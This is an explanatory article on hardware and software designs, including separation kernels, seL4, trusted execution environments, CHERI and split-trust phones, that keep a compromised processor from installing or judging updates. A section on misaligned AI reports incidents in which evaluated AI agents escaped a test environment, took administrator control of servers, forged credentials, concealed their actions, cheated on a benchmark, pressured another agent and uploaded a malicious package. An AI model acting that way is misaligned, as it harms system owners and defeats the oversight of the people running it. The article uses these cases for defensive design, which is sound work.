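# Computer architectures that keep a compromised processor from installing software or judging updates

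## What a compromised processor controls, and which decisions to take away from it

A computer's main processor is the general-purpose chip that runs its operating system and applications. On most machines it also controls what other software will run, because it fetches updates, checks who made them, writes them to storage and starts them. A processor is compromised when an attacker takes control of it, through malicious software or a defect in the chip. The attacker then controls the checks too.

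Several kinds of computer architecture try to break this link by moving some decisions about software to a component that the main processor cannot alter. This component may be a protected mode of the same chip, a small second processor, or a circuit that guards the storage. Phone makers already ship modest versions. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) cites the separate security processor in Apple's products and the security core in Google's Pixel 6. Designers of such hardware have mostly had malware in mind, but a form of the same problem arises when AI systems administer computers.

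### One program, from publisher to execution

A program's publisher, the company or project that releases it, turns the source code into a file of machine instructions, *m*, and computes the file's hash, *H(m)*, a short number of fixed length. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The publisher then combines the hash with a secret number, its private key, to produce a digital signature, *s*. Anyone who has the matching public key can compute *Verify(public key, H(m), s)*, which returns "true" only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash.

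On Windows, for example, a service on the device contacts Microsoft's servers over an encrypted connection and accepts only certificates from Microsoft's own update authority, according to Microsoft's *Windows Update security*. The servers send a list of available updates, and the device decides whether and when to download them. The files themselves may travel over unencrypted connections, from other users' computers, or through delivery networks that Microsoft does not control. Encryption would add little there, so the device relies on verifying signatures and hashes before it installs anything. According to Microsoft's *How Windows Update works*, the update software then puts the files in a temporary folder, stages them, calls an installer and restarts the machine. To run the installed program, the operating system copies it from storage into memory and the processor jumps to its first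 instruction.

Signature checking is a strong defence against someone who tampers with the download in transit. But once the file arrives, software on the main processor carries out every step, so an attacker who controls the operating system doesn't need to forge a signature. The attacker can rewrite *Verify* so that it always returns "true", or replace the stored public key with another. The attacker can also let the genuine file pass the check and then write a different one to disk, or leave the disk alone and change the program in memory after it loads. In each case, the machine can still show its user and the publisher's servers the version number they expect.

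### Why the operating system can override its own checks

Processors divide programs by privilege level. Applications run at a low level, where the chip blocks instructions that operate devices or change memory protection. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a higher level that permits them. Machines that host several operating systems add a hypervisor, a more privileged program that gives each one a simulated computer. Yao and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy with one all-powerful level at the top, and they see this as the reason so many large components must be trustworthy at the same time.

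Anderson (1972) made the same complaint in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which examined for the US Air Force whether people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Operating systems of the time mostly ran with memory protection suspended or set to permit everything, so every part of the system had to be correct. Anderson saw no practical way to establish that for 100,000 instructions or more. Kernels have not become easier to trust since then; Yao and colleagues (2022) count about 1,500 vulnerabilities reported in the Linux kernel between 2016 and 2022.

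An administrator is a kind of user account, not a privilege level of the chip, but Windows does not strongly isolate administrators from the kernel, according to Microsoft security criteria quoted by Dark Reading. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* says that if a bad actor can alter your computer's operating system, it is no longer your computer.

Attackers can also get in through firmware and direct memory access. Firmware is software that manufacturers store in chips on the circuit board and inside devices such as disks and network cards. Some of it starts the machine before the operating system is loaded. Direct memory access lets a device copy data into main memory without the processor handling each piece, so a network card with malicious firmware could use it to overwrite the kernel. Modern machines have a hardware filter that limits which memory each device can reach, but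 the operating system normally programs it. The filter can therefore protect a sound operating system from a malicious device, but it offers much less protection when the operating system is compromised.

All of these parts belong to the machine's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a given security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that the machine runs only code signed by an approved publisher, the trusted computing base of an ordinary computer includes the kernel and its drivers, every process with administrator rights, the startup firmware and the processor itself. The architectures covered here aim to keep that guarantee while relying on fewer components.

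Anderson's proposal, the reference monitor, still sets the standard. It is a component that checks every access a program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with it, that every access pass through it, including the operating system's own, and that it be small enough to analyse and test.

An ordinary update check fails on every count. The kernel can rewrite the check's code in memory. A program can bypass the check by writing straight to disk or injecting instructions into another running program. And because the check's result is only as reliable as the kernel beneath it, the whole kernel has to be analysed. Fixing bugs one by one does not change this. Anderson already knew of successful break-ins to systems whose security depended on repairing all the known bugs.

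### Strong trust and weak trust

A smaller trusted computing base is better, but what its components must withstand also matters. Yao and colleagues distinguish two demands that the word "trusted" usually covers. A component needs *strong trust* if it must withstand hostile input. An operating system that isolates a banking program from malicious programs needs strong trust, because the malicious programs can send it any request at any time in search of a flaw. A component needs only *weak trust* if it only has to work correctly when nobody is attacking it. The same operating system would need only weak trust if it ran nothing but the banking program and that program handled its own network traffic.

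Weak trust is much easier to justify than strong trust. Designers can test a component under the uses they expect, outsiders can inspect its source code, and users can check before use that they have the genuine version. Strong trust requires that a component have no flaw a determined attacker could find, which is realistic only if the component is simple or mathematically proven correct. Yao and colleagues therefore want complex components to serve one security-critical program at a time, with a reset before and after, so that no attacker can interact with them while they are serving that program.

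Suppose a separate component judges each update, while the main processor still downloads the files and hands them over. The component then constantly receives input from a possible attacker, so it needs strong trust however well isolated it is. It therefore has to be simple, with a few file formats, a few commands and very little code that interprets input. The main processor needs less trust, because it only delivers the files, like the delivery networks that Microsoft already declines to trust. It can lose or swap an update, but it cannot make a bad one pass inspection.

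Weak trust also requires that the component was not malicious from the start, for instance through a hidden backdoor. Exclusive use and resets do not protect against a backdoor that came with the product.

### Five depths of compromise

How much an attacker can do depends on which layer of the system they control. An attacker who controls a single application can read and change whatever that application's user can, but the operating system still protects the update process. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the kernel or a driver, or an administrator's password.

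An attacker who controls the *operating system* can use every trick described above. The owner's one remaining remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall everything, which works only if the firmware that starts the installation is sound.

*Firmware* and *hypervisors* run below the operating system. The startup firmware is usually stored in its own memory chip, so compromised firmware survives erasing the disk and can load an altered kernel at every start. A hypervisor provides the memory and disks that the operating systems above it use, so if it is compromised, their checks can run correctly and still return unreliable results.

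The *processor silicon* can also have defects. Some are accidental design flaws. Programs that share a chip can leak secrets to one another through its caches, or through instructions it executes before knowing whether they are needed. In some memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in the row beside it. Other defects may be deliberate, and engineers call these hardware Trojans. Correct software can't fix either kind, because the chip determines what the software actually does.

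A compromised *update publisher* is a different problem, because nothing inside the machine has gone wrong. An attacker may steal the signing key, alter the source code before the publisher compiles it, or work for the publisher. The malicious code then has a valid signature, so even a perfect checker will install it. Anderson likewise worried that an outside developer could leave a "trap door" in commercial software for later use.

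A boundary inside the machine thus protects against compromise at only some of these depths. A separate checker can protect against a bad application, operating system or hypervisor. It protects against bad firmware only if it also controls what the firmware chip contains, and against defects in the main processor only if it does not run on that processor. The boundary does not protect against a bad publisher, but a stricter rule about which updates to accept helps.

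### The decisions to move

The guarantee that only approved code runs depends on five decisions. The table shows who makes each one today and what happens if a compromised main processor is left to make it.

| Decision | Who makes it on an ordinary computer | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into boot storage, the chips and disk areas that hold firmware and operating system | The operating system and its update tools | Malicious code that survives a restart, and sometimes a reinstallation |
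| What may execute | The kernel, which loads programs and marks memory as executable | Code that runs from memory and never touches the disk |
| Which publishers and versions to accept | Update software, using keys stored on the machine | Acceptance of the attacker's own key, or a rollback: an old, validly signed version with known flaws |
| Who may change these rules | Anyone with administrator rights | Permission for anything, after one edit to the rules |
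| Who reports the machine's state | The operating system, describing itself | A clean bill of health for an infected machine |

Taking only some of these decisions away from the main processor protects the machine less than it seems to. If the machine guards its boot storage but not execution, an attacker can run code from memory and break in again after each restart. If it checks an update's publisher but not its version, the attacker can reinstall an older version with known flaws. Even strict rules don't protect the machine if the main processor can edit them.

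The main processor can keep every other job, including running applications, storing documents and fetching updates. It does nearly all the computer's work, so a design that took those jobs away would be too slow or too expensive for most owners. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) also separates security from ordinary computation, with "watchdog" hardware physically apart from the main processor and its operating system.

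This protects integrity, meaning that the machine runs approved code or nothing. Availability is a separate property and much harder to secure, because it requires the machine to keep working and approved updates to arrive. A compromised main processor can drop the update, falsely report that the network is down, or halt. Many existing protections have the same limit. Yao and colleagues point out that the protected areas in today's processors can shield a program's data and code from the operating system, but the operating system still controls when the program gets memory and processor time.

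On some machines, a compromised processor's refusal to work hardly matters, because an outage does much less harm than a hijacking. For an insulin pump, one of the two applications that Yao and colleagues built on their prototype, stopping can be as dangerous as a wrong dose. Refusal can also damage integrity in the longer run. A processor that withholds a security patch keeps the machine on a flawed version, and signature checks cannot detect this because no update reaches them. A component outside the processor's control can detect that an update is overdue and raise an alarm or stop the machine, but it would need its own network connection to get the update.

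### Malware and misaligned AI

The same boundary is needed whoever the attacker is, including a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend. But a designer should make different assumptions about the attacker if it is a misaligned AI.

Malware usually starts inside an application and has to gain higher privileges, but an AI agent that maintains a company's computers may have administrator rights from the start because its job requires them. Anderson similarly distinguished outsiders from the "malicious user" who already has legitimate access, and judged that defences against outsiders were adequate but that most systems had none against the malicious user. According to one of the old rules in Microsoft's *Challenging the 10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy. If the administrator is an AI, the computer's security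 therefore depends entirely on the AI behaving well, unless the AI has no control over the five decisions.

An AI that lacks those rights may be able to obtain them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, pooled about fifteen tests of hacking ability to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen steeply, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, heavily audited networking software, Mythos Preview found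 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Other assessments reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a think-tank commentary, reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

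High test scores do not necessarily mean that a model could break into real machines. ExploitGym, one of the larger benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, describes each flaw to the model and switches off standard protections. The finding about exploitation still matters most here, because models that can exploit flaws shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use. Owners therefore have to install patches faster, as Epoch AI also concludes. That leaves less time to examine each update, which makes a bad update more likely to get through. A design that relies on a flawless kernel is therefore exposed to known flaws if owners patch slowly and to bad updates if they patch quickly.

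That summer, models showed such abilities outside a scored test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had left a test environment with no direct internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the one channel the company had left open, a server from which they could install software packages. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents that took administrator control of this package server and later of a research cluster. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July and revoked the agents' credentials, the agents regained internet access the same day. At one point they obtained the server's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

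The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and by OpenAI's account they were mostly trying to cheat on ExploitGym. If anything, that makes the case more relevant to ordinary machines, because it took only persistence at a task, not a plan to seize computers. The case also bears on who should report a machine's state. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that some agents tried to conceal what they were doing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the secrets they could read included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

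Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence that models can break out, because nothing held the models in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them, and they used basic techniques against real companies that they mostly took for part of the exercise. One incident bears directly on update publishers. A model created an account on the public registry for Python software and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to examine them. The model had not broken into any of the 15 systems beforehand.

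An AI that writes a company's software could do the same from inside, with the company's own signature on the result. A signature proves who released a file but doesn't show that the code is safe. Reviewers may find that hard to judge if the AI is better at hiding flaws than they are at finding them.

The remaining way to attack the system is through people. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume, as a worst case for design, that a superintelligent AI could bribe or blackmail the humans who guard it, but they report no observed case. OpenAI reports a milder incident between AI agents, in which one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Companies that let AI agents review each other's updates should not count those reviews as independent. Human approval calls for the same caution, because an employee who can alone add a publisher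 to the accepted list is part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who can persuade that employee does not need to attack the processor.

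## Isolating security functions on the same processor

The cheapest way to keep security decisions out of the operating system's control is to run the code that makes them in a protected area of the main processor that the operating system cannot access. This requires no extra chip, and the processors in most phones and many servers already have such an area. However, trusted and untrusted code then share the same circuits, so the separation between them is only as reliable as the processor's protection mechanisms and the software that configures them.

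### Imitating separate machines

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, worked out what a security boundary within one processor would have to achieve. Secure systems of the time had a kernel that imposed one policy on every program, usually the military rule that secrets may not flow to people with lower clearance. Some ordinary jobs required breaking this rule. For example, a program that managed the printer queue had to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing, but the rule forbade the deletion. Designers therefore exempted such programs, which then had to be as trustworthy as the kernel.

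Rushby started instead from a set of physically separate computers, each with one job, joined by a few cables. In a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network, for example, one box connects to the computer, another connects to the network, and a cipher unit sits between them. Some packet headers have to bypass the cipher, so a small "censor" on the bypass checks that nothing else gets through. The software in the box connected to the computer is too large to verify, but it doesn't need to be verified, because it can send data to the network only through the cipher or the censor.

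A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement on one processor. It gives each component its own simulated machine and allows only the channels the designer specifies. It succeeds if no component can detect that it shares the processor. The kernel enforces no security policy beyond this separation. An update checker could take the censor's place, with the operating system in one compartment, the driver for boot storage in another, and the checker on the only channel between them.

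Rushby also defined what a proof of separation must show. Take two compartments, RED and BLACK, and let *red(x)* and *black(x)* be the parts of the machine's state *x* that each can observe. Whenever the processor carries out an operation *op* for RED, two equations must hold:

- *red(op(x)) = op′(red(x))*, where *op′* is the matching operation on an imaginary machine that RED has to itself. RED gets exactly the result it would get alone.
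- *black(op(x)) = black(x)*. BLACK observes no change at all.

Four more conditions extend the idea to devices, outputs and the choice of the next operation. A permitted channel between RED and BLACK would break the second equation, so the prover first "cuts" it by replacing the shared memory with two unconnected pieces. If the compartments are then completely isolated, the channel was the only link between them.

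Rushby's working example, which a British military laboratory built for a PDP-11 minicomputer, took up only about 5,000 words of memory. Its builders kept it small by fixing each compartment's memory and devices, letting each compartment run until it yielded the processor, and banning direct memory access. Modern disks and network cards depend on direct memory access, so today's designers have to control it some other way.

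### seL4 and the reach of its proofs

The best-verified kernel of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, meaning that only the few functions needing full privilege run inside it. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs, and a complete Linux system can run beside them in a virtual machine. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's developers. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

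The proofs form a chain, and a computer checks every step. One proof shows that the C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. Another shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Others show that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability between programs, as long as the system's builder sets up their access rights correctly.

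The original proof of the C code took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work. This makes the method far from practical for a kernel like Linux.

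The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no functional defects in the verified code, while developers have found defects in every class of unverified code in the same kernel. The Foundation is judging its own product, but the contrast within one code base is decent evidence that the proofs prevented defects.

The proofs also rest on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware has to behave as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code have to be correct. Any devices with direct memory access must not overwrite the kernel, so someone has to verify their drivers or confine the devices in hardware. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so one program might still learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

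The guarantee also depends heavily on which machine the kernel runs on. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs don't cover start-up or the hardware filter that limits devices' access to memory in any configuration. The version for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, has only the proof of the C code, and that proof leaves out the virtualisation features a designer would normally use to put Windows or Linux in a compartment. The proofs for the 64-bit Arm version cover virtualisation, and the company Proofcraft finished that version's confidentiality proof in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. All the proofs apply to a single processor core. The proofs therefore cover far more of what a designer needs on a supported Arm board than on a desktop PC.

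### Protected areas built into processors

Some chip makers sell processors with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area meant to shield a program from the operating system. The main designs differ in how much they protect and in which component enforces the isolation.

Arm's *TrustZone* splits the whole machine into a normal world and a secure world. Each access to memory or a device carries an extra bit marking its world, and the hardware blocks the normal world from secure resources. A manufacturer can therefore reserve a fingerprint reader or a storage controller for the secure world. The usual operating system runs in the normal world, and a smaller one runs in the secure world. To request a service, the normal operating system executes an instruction that hands control to a monitor program, which saves the processor's state and switches worlds.

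Intel's *SGX* protects a much smaller unit, called an enclave, which is part of one application. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents all other software, including the kernel, from accessing it. The operating system still loads the enclave, assigns its memory and controls when it runs.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's *TDX* protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor that hosts it. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a special processor mode with its own reserved memory. To create a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor must call the module, which gives the machine its own encryption key. The processor encrypts the machine's data on the way to main memory and can detect tampering when it reads the data back. When the virtual machine pauses, the module saves its registers and clears them before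 the hypervisor regains control.

According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), AMD's *SEV-SNP* has the same aim but no central software module. A separate, simpler security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys. The hardware also keeps a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of physical memory. The processor checks this table, so the hypervisor can't quietly replace a page with an older copy or map it elsewhere.

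Arm's newer *Confidential Compute Architecture* (CCA) keeps TrustZone's two worlds and adds two more. The realm world holds protected virtual machines, and the root world holds the most privileged code. A table assigns each page of memory to a world, and only the monitor in the root world can change the table. Inside the realm world, a small management monitor isolates the virtual machines from each other, while an untrusted hypervisor still manages them, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). No production cloud offered CCA in early 2026, as *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes.

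| Design | What it protects | What still has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | One secure world per machine | The processor, the monitor, the secure operating system and its applications |
| SGX | Part of one application | The processor, Intel's supporting enclaves and the enclave's own code |
| TDX | A virtual machine | The processor, the TDX module and its loaders, parts of SGX, and the operating system inside the virtual machine |
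| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor, the security processor's firmware, and the operating system inside the virtual machine |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The processor, the root monitor, the realm management monitor, and the operating system inside the virtual machine |

Every design in the table also depends on the chip's maker. Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, for example, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed is the one they reviewed. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) raises a separate concern, that TrustZone's secure operating system and applications can be relatively large, which brings back some of the problem the boundary was supposed to solve.

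### Why an enclave does not stop an installation

SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA's realms mainly serve customers who want to run a program on a machine they don't trust. Each shields a program or a virtual machine from the software that runs the computer. An owner who wants to control software installation needs instead to restrict the operating system itself.

Even if a designer moves the signature check *Verify* into an enclave, a compromised operating system can still install a malicious update because it still runs the disk driver. It can write the update to disk after the enclave correctly returns "false". It can also skip the check entirely, or submit a genuine update for checking and install a different one.

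A protected virtual machine has the same weakness. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) assumes that a hostile hypervisor can pause, resume, copy and move the virtual machine and control the devices it seems to be using. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX cannot guarantee availability either.

A check is effective only if the operating system cannot bypass it. One way to ensure this is to put the boot storage driver on the checker's side of the boundary, which both TrustZone and a separation kernel allow. Another is to run the operating system inside a virtual machine and have the layer below control which memory may hold executable code. Nemati (2017) took this approach in *Secure System Virtualization*, using a monitor that ran beside Linux on a small hypervisor and blocked attempts to inject code. An enclave can still be useful for holding keys, but another component must enforce the results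 of its checks.

### Confining faults with CHERI

An update checker reads files that an attacker may have written, so a bug in the code that interprets them is dangerous even if the checker is well isolated from the rest of the system. *CHERI*, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, limits what an attacker can reach through such a bug.

In an ordinary program, a pointer is a memory address stored as a plain number, so a bug that changes it can make the program read or overwrite any memory the program has access to. CHERI replaces pointers with *capabilities*, 128-bit values that combine an address with the bounds of the memory it may be used to access and with permissions such as reading or executing. A separate bit, which programs cannot address directly, marks the value as a valid capability. The processor checks the bounds and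 permissions on every access. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears that bit and the capability stops working. Instructions can reduce a capability's bounds and permissions but cannot expand them.

A designer could therefore limit the file-reading part of an update checker to capabilities for the incoming file and a small result area. A malformed update that took over this code still couldn't access the list of accepted publishers.

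Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes a proof about Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. The researchers proved that, within one security domain, no sequence of instructions can increase the set of capabilities that software can reach. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It exposed three errors in the specification that would have broken this property, and Arm fixed them before making the chip.

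The proof covers the design of the instruction set, but not the physical chip, side channels or the effects of several cores running at once. It also assumes that the system software that maps addresses to physical memory is trustworthy. If an attacker controls that software, CHERI's guarantee no longer holds. CHERI is therefore a good way to build the code inside a protected area, but something else must keep a compromised kernel out.

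### Leaks, escapes and design flaws

Two programs on one processor may share its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When one program uses the cache, it may push out the other's data, and the other can measure the delay when reading it again. Processors also use speculative execution, which means running instructions before knowing whether they are needed. This can leave similar traces of data that a program had no right to read.

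Nemati found a way to break isolation through cache effects in systems whose verification had assumed a machine without caches. The proofs were still valid, but they described a simpler processor than the real one. Nemati also proposed countermeasures and a method for including data caches in the proof.

Design flaws can do more damage than leaks. Google worked with Intel in 2025 to examine version 1.5 of the TDX module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. One of them, in a new feature that moves running virtual machines between servers, let a hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely.

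During such a move, the module on the receiving server imports the virtual machine's settings in several pieces, and the hypervisor can interrupt it between pieces. One setting enables debugging, which lets the hypervisor read all of the virtual machine's memory. The module checks that this setting is off when importing it. After that check, a malicious hypervisor could interrupt the import and call the function that sets up new virtual machines, with debugging switched on and another value deliberately invalid. The function failed because of the invalid value but left debugging on, and the import then continued without checking the setting again.

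Cheng and colleagues had listed calls in any order, with valid or invalid inputs, as something TDX must withstand. The flaw shows how hard this becomes as the code grows. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, about three times the size of the seL4 kernel, although 8,034 of them only define settings and tables. Three of the other four flaws were speculative reads, and the fourth exposed up to 8 kilobytes of the module's working memory. Intel fixed all five before publication, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

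AMD's design has also been attacked. In *Lost in the Pages* (2025), a malicious hypervisor recovered program code in WebAssembly, a portable format, from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. It did this by interrupting the virtual machine with page faults and observing its memory accesses. The attack assumes that the victim has not obfuscated or hardened the program, which leaves that defence to the software's developers. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how software alone could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one AMD processor generation. AMD acknowledged the flaw in a security brief.

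Attackers can also break out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor. Even seL4 had a flaw that allowed this, in its x86 virtualisation code, which had no proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, could make the kernel run any code the attacker chose. The same release fixed a crash that also affected verified versions for 32-bit Arm, because the proofs relied on a false assumption that a cache operation was safe. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes an earlier kernel crash in the x86 virtualisation code that had been present since version 4.0.0. All three flaws now have fixes.

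The flaws that most threaten control over software installation are those that let an attacker change the protected code or its data, such as the TDX debugging flaw and the seL4 escape. Leaks are less serious because a signature checker needs a public key, a list of rules and the lowest version number it may accept, none of which is secret. An attacker who reads all of its memory still can't forge an update. Leaks matter more if the protected area also holds private keys, such as those for attestation or disk encryption. They can also help an attacker take control of the protected area. For instance, the 8-kilobyte leak in TDX revealed random values that the module uses to make its memory harder to corrupt.

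### When a shared processor is good enough

Most of these flaws were in software, and the makers repaired them without replacing a chip. This is an advantage of shared processors, although a compromised operating system can block these patches like any others.

Designers can reduce cache leaks by giving each compartment its own part of the cache and clearing other shared state whenever the processor switches between compartments. This leaves every program with a smaller cache and makes switching slower. The seL4 researchers call this approach time protection and have not yet finished proving it. In June 2026, the university group Trustworthy Systems gave a talk about clearing the "roadblocks" to that proof.

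Isolating security functions on the same processor is also cheaper, because a separation kernel or TrustZone needs no new chip. Manufacturers can add protection to devices they already sell, sometimes through a software update.

The best argument for isolating security functions on the same processor is that a separate security chip runs its own firmware, and no complex chip of this kind comes with published proofs as deep as those for the seL4 microkernel. Intel (2026) claims in a marketing report that from 2023 to 2025 AMD disclosed seven times as many flaws as Intel in the firmware of its hardware root of trust, the component whose correctness the rest of the machine depends on. The count is poor evidence of which company is safer, because it comes from a competitor and depends partly on how hard people looked for flaws. But it does show that a security function can still have many flaws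 after it moves to separate hardware.

The proofs will probably matter more as searching for flaws gets easier. Google's team used its Gemini model to help analyse the TDX code. Anthropic reported some of the issues that seL4's developers fixed in version 17.0.0, later in 2026. According to the Foundation's news page, that release dealt with unverified configurations and with code that the proofs do not cover. Designers should expect the next attacks to target such code.

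A shared processor is adequate if the protected layer sits below the operating system and itself controls boot storage and executable memory. The layer has to start first, from storage the operating system cannot change, and program the filter on direct memory access. It should be small and preferably run in a configuration that the proofs cover. It should hold no secret that would let an attacker approve software if it leaked, and the owner needs a way to notice when the layer's patches stop arriving.

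A device with fixed software and a supported Arm processor can come close to this. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, already uses seL4 in mass-produced electric cars, according to Heiser. This is harder on a PC or a cloud server, which runs programs from many sources and needs the less-verified x86 code. An attacker or an AI agent with administrator rights also has a long time to probe the boundary there. If the owner suspects the processor itself, no protected area on it is adequate.

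## Giving security decisions a processor of their own

The alternative to a protected area of the main processor is a second processor with its own memory. An attacker's program then never runs on the hardware that makes the security decisions, so it has no shared cache to measure or shared memory to corrupt. But the two processors still have to exchange messages, and an attacker can target that connection.

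*HECTOR-V* (Nasahl, Werner and colleagues, 2020) compares two places for the second processor. An external chip, such as Google's Titan, is more isolated, but its link to the main processor is slow, and someone holding the device can tap the wires. A small processor on the same piece of silicon has a faster link that is harder to tap. It takes up chip area, but Nasahl and colleagues consider this area negligible compared with a modern multicore processor, because security programs are usually small.

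### A machine with fixed divisions

*Minimizing a Smartphone’s TCB for Security-Critical Programs* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2023) applies this separation to a whole smartphone. Its *split-trust* machine consists of several trust domains, groups of components that are either all trustworthy or all compromised. Each domain has its own memory. One domain runs the ordinary operating system and its applications on a fast processor. Each input or output device has its own domain, with a simple processor that is the only one able to program the device. Other domains run security-critical programs, such as a banking app, and a resource manager decides which domain may use which device.

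The manufacturer fixes these divisions in the wiring. On an ordinary chip, software configures the circuits that separate one program's memory from another's, so every program has to trust that software. On the split-trust machine, nothing can move the boundaries, so an attacker can't either. But a domain also can't lend out its memory or processor, even when it is idle.

The machine's operating system, OctopOS, is a set of separate programs with no central kernel. Each domain has one or more of these programs, which verify the messages they receive from one another. Linux still manages its own processor and memory in the untrusted domain, but it no longer controls any devices. Small modules inside Linux stand in for device drivers and pass its requests to the device domains, so ordinary applications run unchanged.

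### Lending devices through mailboxes

Domains communicate mainly through *mailboxes*, short hardware message queues. One end of a mailbox belongs permanently to one domain, such as the one that runs the screen. The other end has wires to several domains, but a switch inside the mailbox connects only one of them at a time. After a reset, the switch connects the resource manager, which can then lend its end to another domain.

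Each loan has a quota: a maximum number of messages and a maximum time. The resource manager cannot take the mailbox back until the quota runs out or the borrowing domain gives it up. The manager may set the message limit to infinity but not the time limit, so no domain can keep a device forever.

A hostile resource manager might try to end a loan early by resetting one of the domains involved. A small circuit called the *reset guard* prevents this by blocking the reset signal while a loan is running. Once a program has a device, it therefore keeps it for a known period, a guarantee that Yao and colleagues call session availability.

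Suppose a banking program needs the keyboard and screen for a minute so that the user can enter a password.

1. The program requests both devices from the resource manager.
2. The resource manager waits until they are free, resets their domains and lends their mailboxes to the program. During the reset, start-up code in read-only memory wipes whatever the previous user left behind.
3. The program reads a status register in each mailbox, which shows who holds the mailbox and how much quota remains.
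4. The program consults a separate security chip, which keeps a record of the software loaded into each domain. A device's software adds a mark to this record when its first message arrives, so the record also shows whether anyone has used the domain since the reset.
5. Before the loan ends, the program instructs the device's software to stop processing messages until the next reset.

Because of steps 3 and 4, the banking program doesn't have to trust the resource manager. A malicious manager can refuse the request, but it can't present a used domain as clean or secretly shorten the loan. The program has to trust the keyboard and screen software only weakly, because no attacker can reach that software during the session. Yao and colleagues point out that the program doesn't have to trust the fast processor that runs Linux at all, because it never uses that processor.

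An update checker would also benefit from loans that nobody can revoke. The TDX flaw that Google found arose because a hypervisor could interrupt an import halfway and change a setting the module had already checked. A checker that held the storage mailbox for the whole installation could not be interrupted in this way, as long as it finished within its quota.

### What the team proved and built

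These guarantees hold only if four kinds of hardware component withstand attack: the mailboxes, the reset guard, the read-only memory that holds the start-up code, and an *arbiter*. The arbiter is a switch that permits direct memory access only while a device is serving the untrusted domain, and the copying circuit behind it is wired only to that domain's memory. Yao and colleagues wrote all four in 1,630 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and 800 lines of Python.

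They then proved 20 theorems about these components, 13 of them about the mailbox. One theorem covers the end of a loan:

*If remaining messages = 0 or remaining time = 0, then owner = resource manager.*

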